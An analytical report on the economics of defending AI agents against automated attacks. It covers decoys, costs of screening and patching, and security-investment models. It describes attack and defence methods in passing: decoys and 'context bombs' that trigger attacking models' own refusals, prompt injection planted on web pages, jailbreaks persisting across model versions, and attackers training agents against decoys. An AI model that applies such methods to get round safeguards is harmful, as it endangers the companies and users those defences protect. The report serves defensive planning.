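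Decoys cost little to run. Tracebit's are fixed, so they use no computing when an agent reads them. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that diverts attackers into an isolated copy of an application, where a model responds to them. Planning cost about $2 per application, and the responding model cost $1.76 to $1.92 per attacked run. In each run, the attacking agent read 9 to 14 million tokens, mostly cheap cached text, and wrote about 250,000. At assumed prices of 50 cents per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the attacker would spend roughly $6 to $10. The defender would pay less than the attacker, and almost only when attacked, though it must also keep the spare copy ready.

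### Attackers who know about the decoys

Knowing that decoys exist doesn't necessarily help an attacker. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), Tracebit repeated the Tularosa study, first run on human hackers, with AI attackers and found that telling them about possible decoys sharply lowered their success. An agent that suspects a trap may also avoid real targets. The fake security report worked this way, and on its own it cut successful runs from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40 for the four most easily fooled models. Another experiment, Honeyquest, found no such benefit from a warning, but its models only made single judgements about what they saw early in an attack and did not carry one out.

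*Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examines defences that return convincing but false successes to a program searching for attacks. Attackers can use a stricter judge to reject more of these false successes, but it also rejects real ones.

In an invented example, 1,000 attempts cost $20 and produce 20 real successes, so each success costs $1 without deception. If the defence adds 180 false successes and a person has to check all 200 at $1 each, a real success costs $11. If the attacker adapts by using a strict judge that rejects 90% of the false successes and half of the real ones, 18 false and 10 real successes are left to check. The total is then $48, or $4.80 per real success, which is still nearly five times the cost without deception.

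Training could further reduce this advantage. Tracebit expects its research to enter models' training data before long, and has already found more capable models harder to deceive. Attackers could also train agents directly against decoys, since those sold to many customers are available to attackers too. The 23-fold figure applies to agents that had not been trained against these decoys, and defenders would have to keep changing the decoys to preserve the effect.

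The same uncertainty applies to the earlier method in Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), which hides short texts in a decoy password to trigger an attacking model's own safety refusals. Across five models, the share of attacks that gained full control of the account fell from 57% to 5%. Tracebit had not tested models stripped of their safety training, which have few refusals left to trigger. The texts could also stop the defending company's own agents if they read them. Better placement can reduce this risk but not remove it.

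### The cost of screening every interaction

If a service handles 10 million interactions a day and each check costs $0.0001, screening costs $1,000 a day. An attacker who makes 100 attempts a day at 2 cents each spends $2 a day. If the attacker stops for a month, the defender still spends $30,000 on screening to be ready when the attempts resume.

Whether the defender can afford a check depends more on the cost of the interaction being screened than on this ratio of 500 to 1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. An interaction with 2,000 tokens read and 500 written therefore costs 3.6 cents, and a check at $0.0001 adds 0.3%. The same check adds 10% on a small model that costs a tenth of a cent per interaction, and cheap models like this often need screening most.

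Checking in two stages lowers the cost. If the more expensive check costs $0.0001 per interaction and only 5.5% of interactions need it, the daily bill falls from $1,000 to $55, plus a tiny amount for the first-stage probe.

Wrong refusals may then cost more than the computing. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 0.05%, the service would refuse 5,000 interactions a day. If half were harmless and each wasted a minute of someone's time, valued at $20 an hour, the loss would be about $830 a day, 15 times the cost of the checks. Halving the wrong refusals would save over $400 a day, far more than cheaper computing could.

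### Patching before the attack pays

The defender's main reply to cheap attempts is to shorten the useful life of an attack. Suppose that a reusable attack cost $300 to find, that 1,000 agents an hour visit the page where the attacker planted it, and that it succeeds on 2% of them and earns $1 each time. It brings in $20 an hour and pays for itself after 15 hours. If the developer patches every copy of the agent before then, the attacker loses money. In general:

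payback time = F / (visits per hour × p × V)

The answer changes greatly with the attacker's circumstances:

| Situation | Income per hour | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $20 | 15 hours |
| Probes stop four in five successes | $4 | 75 hours |
| Ten times as many visits | $200 | 1.5 hours |
| Each success earns $48 | $960 | 19 minutes |
| Attacker adapts an old attack for $30 | $20 | 1.5 hours |

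Probes and patches work better together, because a lower success rate gives the developer more time to patch. Fast patching deters small thefts from a modest number of agents, but few companies could patch within 19 minutes. In the last row, a partial patch lets the attacker repair the attack for a tenth of the original cost, so the developer has to stop the repaired attack ten times as fast.

Measured patching times for deployed agents are hard to find. The nearest figure is for a policy change. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that within 48 hours Anthropic reversed an unpopular safeguard that limited some of the model's help without telling the user. That change needed no new defence, so finding and testing a fix for an unfamiliar injection could well take longer. In 48 hours the example attack would earn $960, for a profit of $660. A 48-hour patch would make the attack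 unprofitable only if fewer than about 312 agents an hour visited the page.

Other evidence suggests that some weaknesses last for months, such as the one exploited by the published jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek's next model. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks that testers had developed on Opus 4.7 still worked on later models that had no additional safeguards. Updating a classifier or blocking a known text should be faster than retraining the model, but an adaptive attacker may need only a small change to get past either defence.

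The attacker's 15 hours also start when the attack goes live, but the developer can start work only after noticing it. By the time the attack breaks even, it has taken $1 each from 300 people, many of whom may never notice. More computing may not speed up the investigation much either. *Beyond Success Rate* found that success in defensive investigations depended more on disciplined use of tools and records than on how much reasoning a model did.

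A developer can also switch off the affected function while working on a patch. If the service with 10 million interactions a day disabled payments for those 15 hours, and 1% of interactions involved a payment, it would block 62,500 purchases to prevent $300 in thefts. At a margin of 10 cents per purchase, that would cost $6,250. Refunding the victims would be far cheaper, and reversing the payments would also take the money back from the attacker. Switching payments off makes sense when each theft is large or when the money can't be recovered.

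## Economic models of how much defenders should spend

Deciding whether to switch off payments for 15 hours means comparing the cost of a defence with the losses it prevents. Economists make the same comparison for a company's whole security budget. Their standard model treats attackers as a fixed hazard, like fire, while in newer models attackers respond to prices and defences.

### The Gordon–Loeb rule

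Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a company that would lose an amount L if someone breached a set of its information. With no further spending, the chance of a breach is v, so the expected loss is vL. Spending z lowers the chance to S(z), and the company's net benefit is

(v − S(z))L − z

A company should spend until one more dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss. Suppose the expected loss is $100,000 a year and every $20,000 spent halves the remaining expected loss. The first $20,000 prevents $50,000 of losses and the second prevents $25,000, but the third prevents only $12,500. The best amount is about $36,000. That leaves an expected loss of about $29,000, and reducing it further would cost more than it saves.

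For two broad classes of the function S, as *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains, the best amount never exceeds vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss. Varying the price of protection in the example shows why there is a limit:

| Cost of halving the remaining risk | Best spending | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $10,200 | $2,900 |
| $20,000 | $35,900 | $28,900 |
| $50,000 | $23,600 | $72,100 |
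| $70,000 or more | Nothing | $100,000 |

Defenders should spend the most when protection is moderately effective, because very effective protection needs little money and ineffective protection isn't worth much. Gordon and Loeb also found that a company should not necessarily concentrate on its most vulnerable information, because that information may be too expensive to protect. For example, if an agent runs on a weak model, taking away its payment account may be cheaper than hardening the agent.

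The 37% is a ceiling, not a recommended share, and it applies only if returns diminish smoothly. A control that does nothing until it is complete and then stops every breach is worth buying at any price up to the full $100,000. Strict rules about where an agent may send data could be closer to this case than a filter, because one missing rule may still let data out.

The attacker in this model never responds. A company can enter a higher v when attacks become cheaper, but the model can't predict how much higher v should be. It also leaves out the possibility that defence may make the attacker give up.

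### How much blocking it takes to deter an attacker

Suppose that a defence blocks a share b of attempts and every other attempt succeeds. With c for the cost of an attempt and V for the prize, as before, the attacker's expected profit per attempt is (1 − b)V − c. Attacking loses money when

b > 1 − c/V

*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) derives this condition for attackers and defenders who both use AI. The table applies it to the company in the example, again assuming that each halving of the risk costs $20,000.

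| Cost of an attempt as a share of the prize | Blocking needed | Cost of that much blocking |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 80% | $46,000 |
| One tenth | 90% | $66,000 |
| One hundredth | 99% | $133,000 |
| One thousandth | 99.9% | $199,000 |

Under the Gordon–Loeb rule, the company's spending and remaining losses total about $65,000. Deterrence removes the remaining losses, so it is the better choice when an attempt costs a fifth of the prize and about equally good when an attempt costs a tenth. When an attempt costs a thousandth of the prize, deterrence costs three times as much as accepting some attacks. Deterring a 2-cent attempt at a $3.20 prize, the earlier estimate for a phishing click, requires blocking 99.4% of attempts. If the prize is a $48 purchase, the company must block 99.96%.

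The table probably understates the cost of the highest levels, because the last attacks are the hardest to recognise and a stricter filter blocks more legitimate work. If each halving cost twice as much as the one before, ten halvings would cost over $20 million.

Blocking is only one way to meet the condition. At 90% blocking, the $3.20 attack becomes unprofitable if account fees or bans raise the cost of an attempt from 2 cents to 32, or if trouble monetising the attack reduces the prize to 20 cents.

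Bashir and colleagues also simulated populations of agents that both attack and defend, and that copy whichever agents do best. When any agent could meet any other, attacking and defending strategies coexisted under a wide range of conditions. When agents on a grid met only their four neighbours, defenders formed clusters and drove out attackers under many more conditions. Prompt injection on public web pages seems closer to the first case, because any agent may read those pages.

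### Detection that ends a campaign

The demand for 99% blocking assumes that the attacker can keep trying. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, model phishing against an organisation in which a single alert lets the defenders find and remove every message in the campaign. After N messages, the chance of an undetected intrusion is

[1 − (1 − click rate)^N] × (chance that a message raises no alert)^N

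More messages make a click more likely but also make an alert more likely, so there is a best number to send.

| Case | Click rate | Reported by a person | Caught by a machine | Best number of messages | Chance of undetected intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3% | 1.5% | 1% | 26 | 28% |
| AI writes as well as a skilled person | 30% | 0.5% | 1% | 9 | 84% |
| Detection improves too | 30% | 0.5% | 25% | 2 | 28% |

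A detector that catches one message in four cancels the whole benefit of better writing, but only because one alert lets defenders trace the rest. If the detector only blocked the messages it caught, an attacker who sent nine would still get at least one click about 90% of the time. Lohn and Jackson acknowledge that defenders may not always be able to trace the other messages.

The detectors in the phishing trials caught from 1 email in 3,949 to 97% of emails, a far wider range than the 1% and 25% in this model. An attacker facing the best detector would do best to send a single message, with about a 1% chance of success, while one facing the worst would keep nearly all the benefit of better writing.

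Even in the third case, an automated attacker that sent two messages to each of 1,000 organisations would achieve about 280 undetected intrusions, unless the organisations shared their alerts.

### When defending stops being worthwhile

Better attacks can also make a defender give up. Guo and colleagues describe an object worth V that passes entirely to the attacker if an attack succeeds. Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds despite the defence, and let C_A and C_D be the attacker's and defender's costs. Attacking is worthwhile when p > C_A/V. An undefended object is certain to be lost, so defending is worthwhile only when p < 1 − C_D/V.

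If V is $1,000, an attack costs $10 and a defence costs $300, attacking pays when p is above 1% and defending pays when it is below 70%. Between those limits both sides spend money. If better attacks push p to 75%, the defender does better to stop spending and accept the loss, which puts it in what Guo and colleagues call the defence withdrawal zone. (One line of their appendix prints the inequality for this zone the wrong way round.)

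They expect AI to raise p at first, because extra spending on attacks will raise it faster than extra spending on defence lowers it. Attackers can retry after a failure, while defenders have to test each repair and install it everywhere. Hospital systems, for example, take 471 days on average to install one. The forecast comes from this assumption about the two kinds of spending, not from the model itself, and under the opposite assumption p would fall.

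Assuming that an undefended attack always succeeds makes defence look too attractive. If the attack would succeed only half the time and a breach costs the victim $1,000, a $300 defence is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a breach below 20%. Assuming that the defender loses only what the attacker gains can make defence look less attractive than it is. If a breach costs the victim $3,000 and is certain without a defence, the same $300 defence is worthwhile if it cuts that chance below 90%.

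### Spending that grows with deployment

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a company that decides both how widely to use AI and how much to spend on security. Let α be the amount of deployment, d the security spending, θ the AI's capability and λ a measure of how much harm a breach does. The chance of a breach is α/(α + d), and the damage is λαθ. Damage increases with capability because Choi assumes companies give more capable agents more access.

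Expected damage is therefore λθα²/(α + d). One more unit of security lowers it by λθα²/(α + d)², and the company should spend until this equals one unit. That gives

d = α(√(λθ) − 1)

and a breach chance of 1/√(λθ). When λθ is 1 or less, the company spends nothing on this kind of security.

When λθ is 4, the company spends one unit on security for each unit of deployment and has a 50% chance of a breach. When λθ is 16, it spends three units and the chance is 25%. Expected damage per unit of deployment still doubles, from two units to four, because each breach does four times as much harm.

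Security costs can make a company use an AI less as it becomes more capable. With Choi's value of λ for healthcare, the best amount of deployment falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, then rises to 1.68 at a capability of 5. In retail, where breaches cost less, deployment rises throughout. The fall disappears if a company can use a better agent without giving it more access. In a survey that Choi cites, 74% of organisations give agents more privileges than they need, which suggests that many companies don't limit access well.

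Choi's attacker doesn't respond to prices, but counting each unit of deployment as k units of exposure extends the formula to cheaper attacks. The best spending becomes α(√(kλθ) − k). If k rises from 1 to 4, a company with λθ = 16 should increase its security from three units to four per unit of deployment, and its chance of a breach still doubles to 50%. A company with λθ = 4 should cut its security from one unit to zero. Cheaper attacks can lead companies to spend more where breaches are serious and less where they are minor, much as in Guo and colleagues' withdrawal zone.

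### Defences that make attackers spend more

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker who has two reasons to invest in AI. AI makes attacks stronger, and it makes the defender's existing defences less effective. The second benefit is zero if the target has no defences, and it grows as the defender adds them.

In an invented example based on Bono's formula, the attacker's AI makes attacks 1.5 times as strong and halves the effectiveness of each unit of defence:

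| Units of defence | Breach chance before the attacker invests | Breach chance afterwards | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 3 | 20% | 37.5% | 17.5 points |
| 20 | 4.5% | 12% | 7.5 points |

A moderate defence nearly doubles the attacker's return on AI, and a strong one lowers it again. Bono found that the amount the attacker chooses to invest rises and falls in the same way. Each increase in defence still lowers the chance of a breach. But a company that measures its defences before attackers have adapted will overestimate how well those defences work, as in the Shade tests.

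Bono then considers a defender with several points of entry, such as email, web pages and shared documents. If the defender divides a fixed capacity for analysing signals among ten of them, and what it learns at one doesn't help at the others, the attacker's relative advantage from extra spending is ten times what it would be with a single point of entry. That multiple falls to 1.8 if half the value of each signal carries over. If all of it carries over, the number of entry points doesn't matter. Connecting existing alarms may therefore be a better use of money than buying another filter.

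### When deterrence costs less than absorbing attacks

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model a race to find a weakness. (In a Stackelberg model one side commits first, here the defender, and the other side responds.) If the defender finds the weakness first, the attacker gets nothing. If the attacker finds it first, the attacker earns money for as long as the repair takes. The attacker gives up when

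discovery rate × repair rate ≥ (attacker's income per hour × search speed) / cost of search effort

The two rates on the left are the defender's. Faster repair helps to deter attackers for the same reason that fast patching does.

If attacks become a hundred times cheaper, the right side grows a hundredfold, but the defender can offset this by making both discovery and repair ten times as fast. A defender relying on blocking alone would have to cut the share of attacks that get through to a hundredth of its previous level.

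Deterrence may still cost more than it saves. Majumdar and Chavan compare a defender who can buy both faster discovery and faster repair with one who can buy only faster discovery. The figures in the table are calculated from their formulas and are in the model's own units of money.

| Cost of the attacker's effort | Best extra spending | Chance of compromise | Total cost to the defender | Total cost if repair can't improve |
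|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Discovery and repair | 0% (deterred) | 2.58 | 3.40 |
| 0.25 | Discovery and repair | 58% | 3.71 | 5.73 |
| 0.125 | Repair only | 73% | 4.10 | 6.57 |

When an attack costs less than 0.6, the defender does better to let some attacks succeed and end them quickly. At a cost of 0.125, the defender spends nothing extra on discovery. Faster repair hardly changes the chance of compromise, which would otherwise be 79%, but it cuts the expected duration of a compromise by more than half. When attacks cost 4 or more, the existing defences deter the attacker without extra spending.

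A defender that loses more per hour of compromise can justify spending more on deterrence. If attacks become ten times cheaper, discovery must too for deterrence through discovery to remain worthwhile.

### Prevention, response, smaller losses or less deployment

In these models, prevention works best when an attempt is expensive compared with its prize, or when detecting one attempt exposes many others. As attempts become cheaper, Majumdar and Chavan's results favour moving money from prevention to repair. Lohn and Jackson reached a similar conclusion about ordinary software. They found that automating exploit writing helps attackers more than automating patch writing helps defenders, but that installing patches faster could matter more than either. For about half of all vulnerabilities, around 100 days passed before half of the affected systems had installed the patch.

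A repair is worth much more if it covers a family of attacks. Suppose 100 attacks fall into ten families of ten, and testing turns up one of the 100 at random in each round. Majumdar and Chavan's formula gives an average of 519 rounds to fix all the attacks one at a time, but 29 to fix them a family at a time. Both figures assume later updates don't undo earlier repairs.

Limiting the harm from each breach can increase total expected damage. In Choi's healthcare example at a capability of 2, halving λ raises the best amount of deployment from 1.00 to 2.17 and increases the company's profit almost fivefold. The chance of a breach also rises, from 50% to 71%, because the company spends less on prevention when each breach does less harm. Total expected damage rises by about half. This outcome benefits the company but may not benefit others who suffer from its breaches.

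Some measures that reduce the victim's loss leave the attacker's prize unchanged. Insurance, for instance, pays a company back after a theft but doesn't discourage the thief, and it weakens the company's reason to pay for deterrence. A spending limit on an agent reduces both the loss and the prize, so it is the better purchase when it costs about the same as insurance.

Using agents less is worthwhile when a company can't separate the useful work from the dangerous access. Choi's calculation applies to individual tasks as well as to a whole company. An agent that can sort mail but not send it may keep most of its value with a small fraction of the risk.

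### Who should pay

*Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow, 2016) makes clear that L in the model is the loss to the company itself. A company that follows the model will ignore its customers' losses, except where it bears those losses through refunds, lawsuits or lost business.

Choi accounts for outsiders' losses by multiplying λ by 1 + e, where e is what outsiders lose for each dollar the company loses. If λθ is 4 and outsiders lose three times as much as the company, counting their losses raises λθ to 16. The company should then spend three units on security per unit of deployment instead of one. It should also deploy less. For a company with a capability of 2 and high gains from good organisation (6 in Choi's units), the best amount falls from 5 to 1.

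A regulator who could limit deployment but not security spending would have to be even stricter. In this example the best limit is zero, because the company would still spend only one unit on security per unit of deployment. Rules that make companies improve their security can therefore allow more use of AI than rules that only restrict its use.

AI agents complicate the choice of who should bear the loss, because several parties can reduce it. Suppose that 1,000 companies use the same agent and each expects to lose $1,000 a year to prompt injection. The developer can halve the losses by spending $100,000 on a more resistant model. Each company can halve its remaining losses by spending $100 on tighter permissions. If the developer and all the companies act, total losses fall from $1 million to $250,000 at a cost of $200,000.

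If the companies bear all the losses, they tighten permissions, but the developer has no direct reason to harden the model. If the developer bears them all, it hardens the model, but the companies don't tighten permissions. Losses are $500,000 in both cases. Adding the second measure would save a further $250,000 for $100,000, so both sides have a reason to act when each bears at least 40% of the losses. A developer that bears most of the losses could also build tight permissions into the product.

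Leaving the losses with users works worst in this example because they can't retrain the model or set the company's permissions. They could switch to a safer product, but it's hard to tell which one is safer because published attack success rates are hard to compare. Users can still refuse a suspicious payment, so bearing a small share of the loss might keep them attentive.

Bono argues that companies spend too much on private defence and too little on shared detection. When one company strengthens its defences, attackers move on to another, so part of the spending only shifts harm between companies. Shared detection helps everybody, but each contributor receives only part of the benefit. He makes an economic argument for this but doesn't prove it formally.

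The argument about private defence applies when an attacker must choose among targets. It applies less well when one planted text reaches many companies' agents, because one company's defence then does not divert attacks to the others. It may even protect them, because the attacker has fewer successes over which to spread the fixed cost of developing the attack, and so may not develop it.

The argument for shared detection applies to both kinds of attacker. A developer can see attacks on all its customers, so it can provide some shared detection without any agreement between them. Detecting attacks that move between different developers' products requires competitors to cooperate, and each would rather receive warnings than pay to produce them.

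### Which inputs have been measured

Most of the numbers in these models are illustrations, and the measured ones often come from other settings.

| Input | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | Tests report fees and token counts; the 2 cents used here is an assumption |
| Attack success rate | Many measurements, which vary widely with the attacker and the task |
| Value of a success | An industry payoff and a marketing conversion rate for phishing; no comparable figure for agents |
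| Harm per breach (Choi's λ) | IBM's average breach costs by industry, used only to rank industries |
| Losses to outsiders (Choi's e) | Chosen for illustration |
| Lost effectiveness of defences (Bono) | No measured values; the shape of the curve is an assumption |
| Discovery and repair rates (Majumdar and Chavan) | Chosen for illustration |
| Click and alert rates (Lohn and Jackson) | Approximate figures for the case without AI, projections for the others |
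| Patch installation times | Measured for ordinary software, with little data on agents |

Despite this uncertainty, the deterrence condition holds for any values of c and V, because it is arithmetic. But the rise and fall of attack spending in Bono's model depends on how quickly AI erodes a defence. The value of 0.6 at which the defender in Majumdar and Chavan's model stops deterring attackers has no equivalent in dollars.

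A company setting a budget most needs better data on the Gordon–Loeb function S, which gives the risk that remains at each level of spending. Tests of probes and classifiers usually compare a system with and without one defence, which gives only two points on the curve. To apply the rule, the company needs the slope at its current level of spending. It could estimate this by running the same adaptive attacker against its agent at three or four levels of protection and recording the cost of each.
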